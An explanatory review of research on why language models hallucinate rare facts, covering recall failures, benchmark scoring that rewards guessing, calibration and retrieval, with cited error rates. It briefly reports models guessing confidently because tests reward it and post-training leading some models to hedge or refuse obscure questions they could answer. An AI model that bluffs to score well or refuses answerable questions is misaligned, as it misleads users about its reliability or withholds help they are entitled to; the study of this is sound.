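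More text doesn't always reduce the number of missing facts. Suppose a million birthday statements include 200,000 that appear once, and we add another million about celebrities who are already well covered. The share that appear once falls from 20% to 10%, and the bound falls with it. But the added statements contain no information about anyone else. If average error falls, it is only because questions drawn from the new mixture are more often about celebrities. More text from the original mixture would help with the missing people it mentioned, though it would also introduce new people who appear only once.

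An earlier version of the argument appeared in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which estimates that few titles of academic articles are missing from training data. There should therefore be no statistical reason for models to invent titles, but they still do. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) found that GPT-4.1 reproduced references almost word for word only for papers with more than about 1,000 citations. Missing data is unlikely to explain most of the errors on less-cited papers, so the remaining explanations are limited capacity and failures of recall.

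### Facts that models store but fail to recall

Several studies suggest that recent models get rare facts wrong partly because they fail to recall what they have stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that leading models store rare facts at rates close to those for popular ones, but retrieve them less reliably when they have to answer directly, without reasoning first. *Dreaming Up Authors* found, from recognition tests and the models' internal activity, that models often had information about a paper's authors that they failed to produce.

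Hu and colleagues tested this by asking about the decisive facts separately. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with little reasoning, answered both questions correctly for 76% of the pairs of scientists, but chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those pairs. Across the eight settings, between 36% and 80% of errors occurred on pairs for which the model had answered both questions correctly. The table shows error rates for prompts with only the scientists' names and for prompts with a profile of each.

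| Model | Names, little reasoning | Names, more reasoning | Profiles, little reasoning | Profiles, more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 6.2% | 0.2% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% | 10.6% | 3.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 10.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% | 3.1% | 0% | 0% |

(Gemini helped write the questions, so its low error rates may not be comparable with the others.)

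More reasoning greatly reduced the errors of Claude and DeepSeek, slightly reduced those of GPT-5.2 and didn't help Gemini. No model learned anything new between the two runs, so any drop in errors came from better use of what the model had already stored.

These results can be consistent with the biography experiments, in which small models stored almost no rare facts. If the threshold keeps following the measured power law, a model 100 times as large can store facts roughly 200 to 370 times rarer. The largest models could then store many facts that the small ones could not, and recall would become the main obstacle. Some facts would still be too rare to store, and nobody has tested the power law in models that large.

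*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes another way a stored fact can be lost. Many systems discard improbable tokens before choosing the next one, to keep their text coherent. If the right name is among the discarded tokens, the system cannot produce it, even though the model gave it some probability.

### Why models guess instead of abstaining

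OpenAI argues in *Why language models hallucinate* that hallucinations are avoidable, even though no model can answer every question, because a model that can't recall a fact could say so. In their paper of the same name, Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, think models guess partly because developers aim for high scores on tests that reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Of the ten popular tests they reviewed, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

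They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A model whose answer has probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points, which is positive only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points, so a guess with a 30% chance of being right has an expected score of −1.8. Abstaining scores zero and is the better choice.

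Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) restate the argument in their *Nature* paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The argument shows that guessing is the best strategy on these tests, but not how much of any particular model's behaviour comes from them. Post-training can also discourage guessing. Badhe and colleagues cite evidence that it teaches some models to hedge or refuse when questions are obscure, even if they could have answered. Both guessing and excessive caution can make a model's answers a poor guide to its chance of being right. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after post-training.

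Changing the scoring would work best where the model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. External data can make that confidence a better guide. Ni and colleagues trained a small network to predict whether an answer was right from the model's confidence alone, then added the co-occurrence count from Wikipedia. Both versions corrected the general level of confidence and were well calibrated on average, but the count helped identify which answers were wrong. The version with the count correctly separated right answers from wrong ones 82.6% of the time, compared with 77.1% without it.

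### Looking up the answer

Retrieval avoids much of the problem by searching for relevant documents and adding them to the prompt, so the model doesn't need to have stored the fact or be able to recall it. This can work well when the right document is available. With the profiles in Hu and colleagues' test, no error rate was above 3.4%, and six of the eight were zero. *Dreaming Up Authors* recommends retrieval for naming a paper's authors, because even recent models are unreliable when answering from memory.

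Including the facts of a case in the prompt doesn't give a model the knowledge needed to interpret them. Badhe and colleagues cite a medical test in which openly available models failed to identify about 60% of rare diseases, even when the prompt included the patient's signs and symptoms.

Retrieval can also fail when the documents don't contain the answer. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) tested models on collections of invented documents and included questions about people and things that appeared in none of them. With about 128,000 tokens of documents, DeepSeek-V3 got 88.3% of the questions about a single document right, but it invented answers to 30.4% of the questions the documents didn't answer. GLM-4.6's share of invented answers rose from 10.2% to 78.6% when the prompt contained more text. Most of the models tested invented more answers as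 the amount of text grew, so adding documents to cover a rare fact can make a false answer more likely if none of them contains it.
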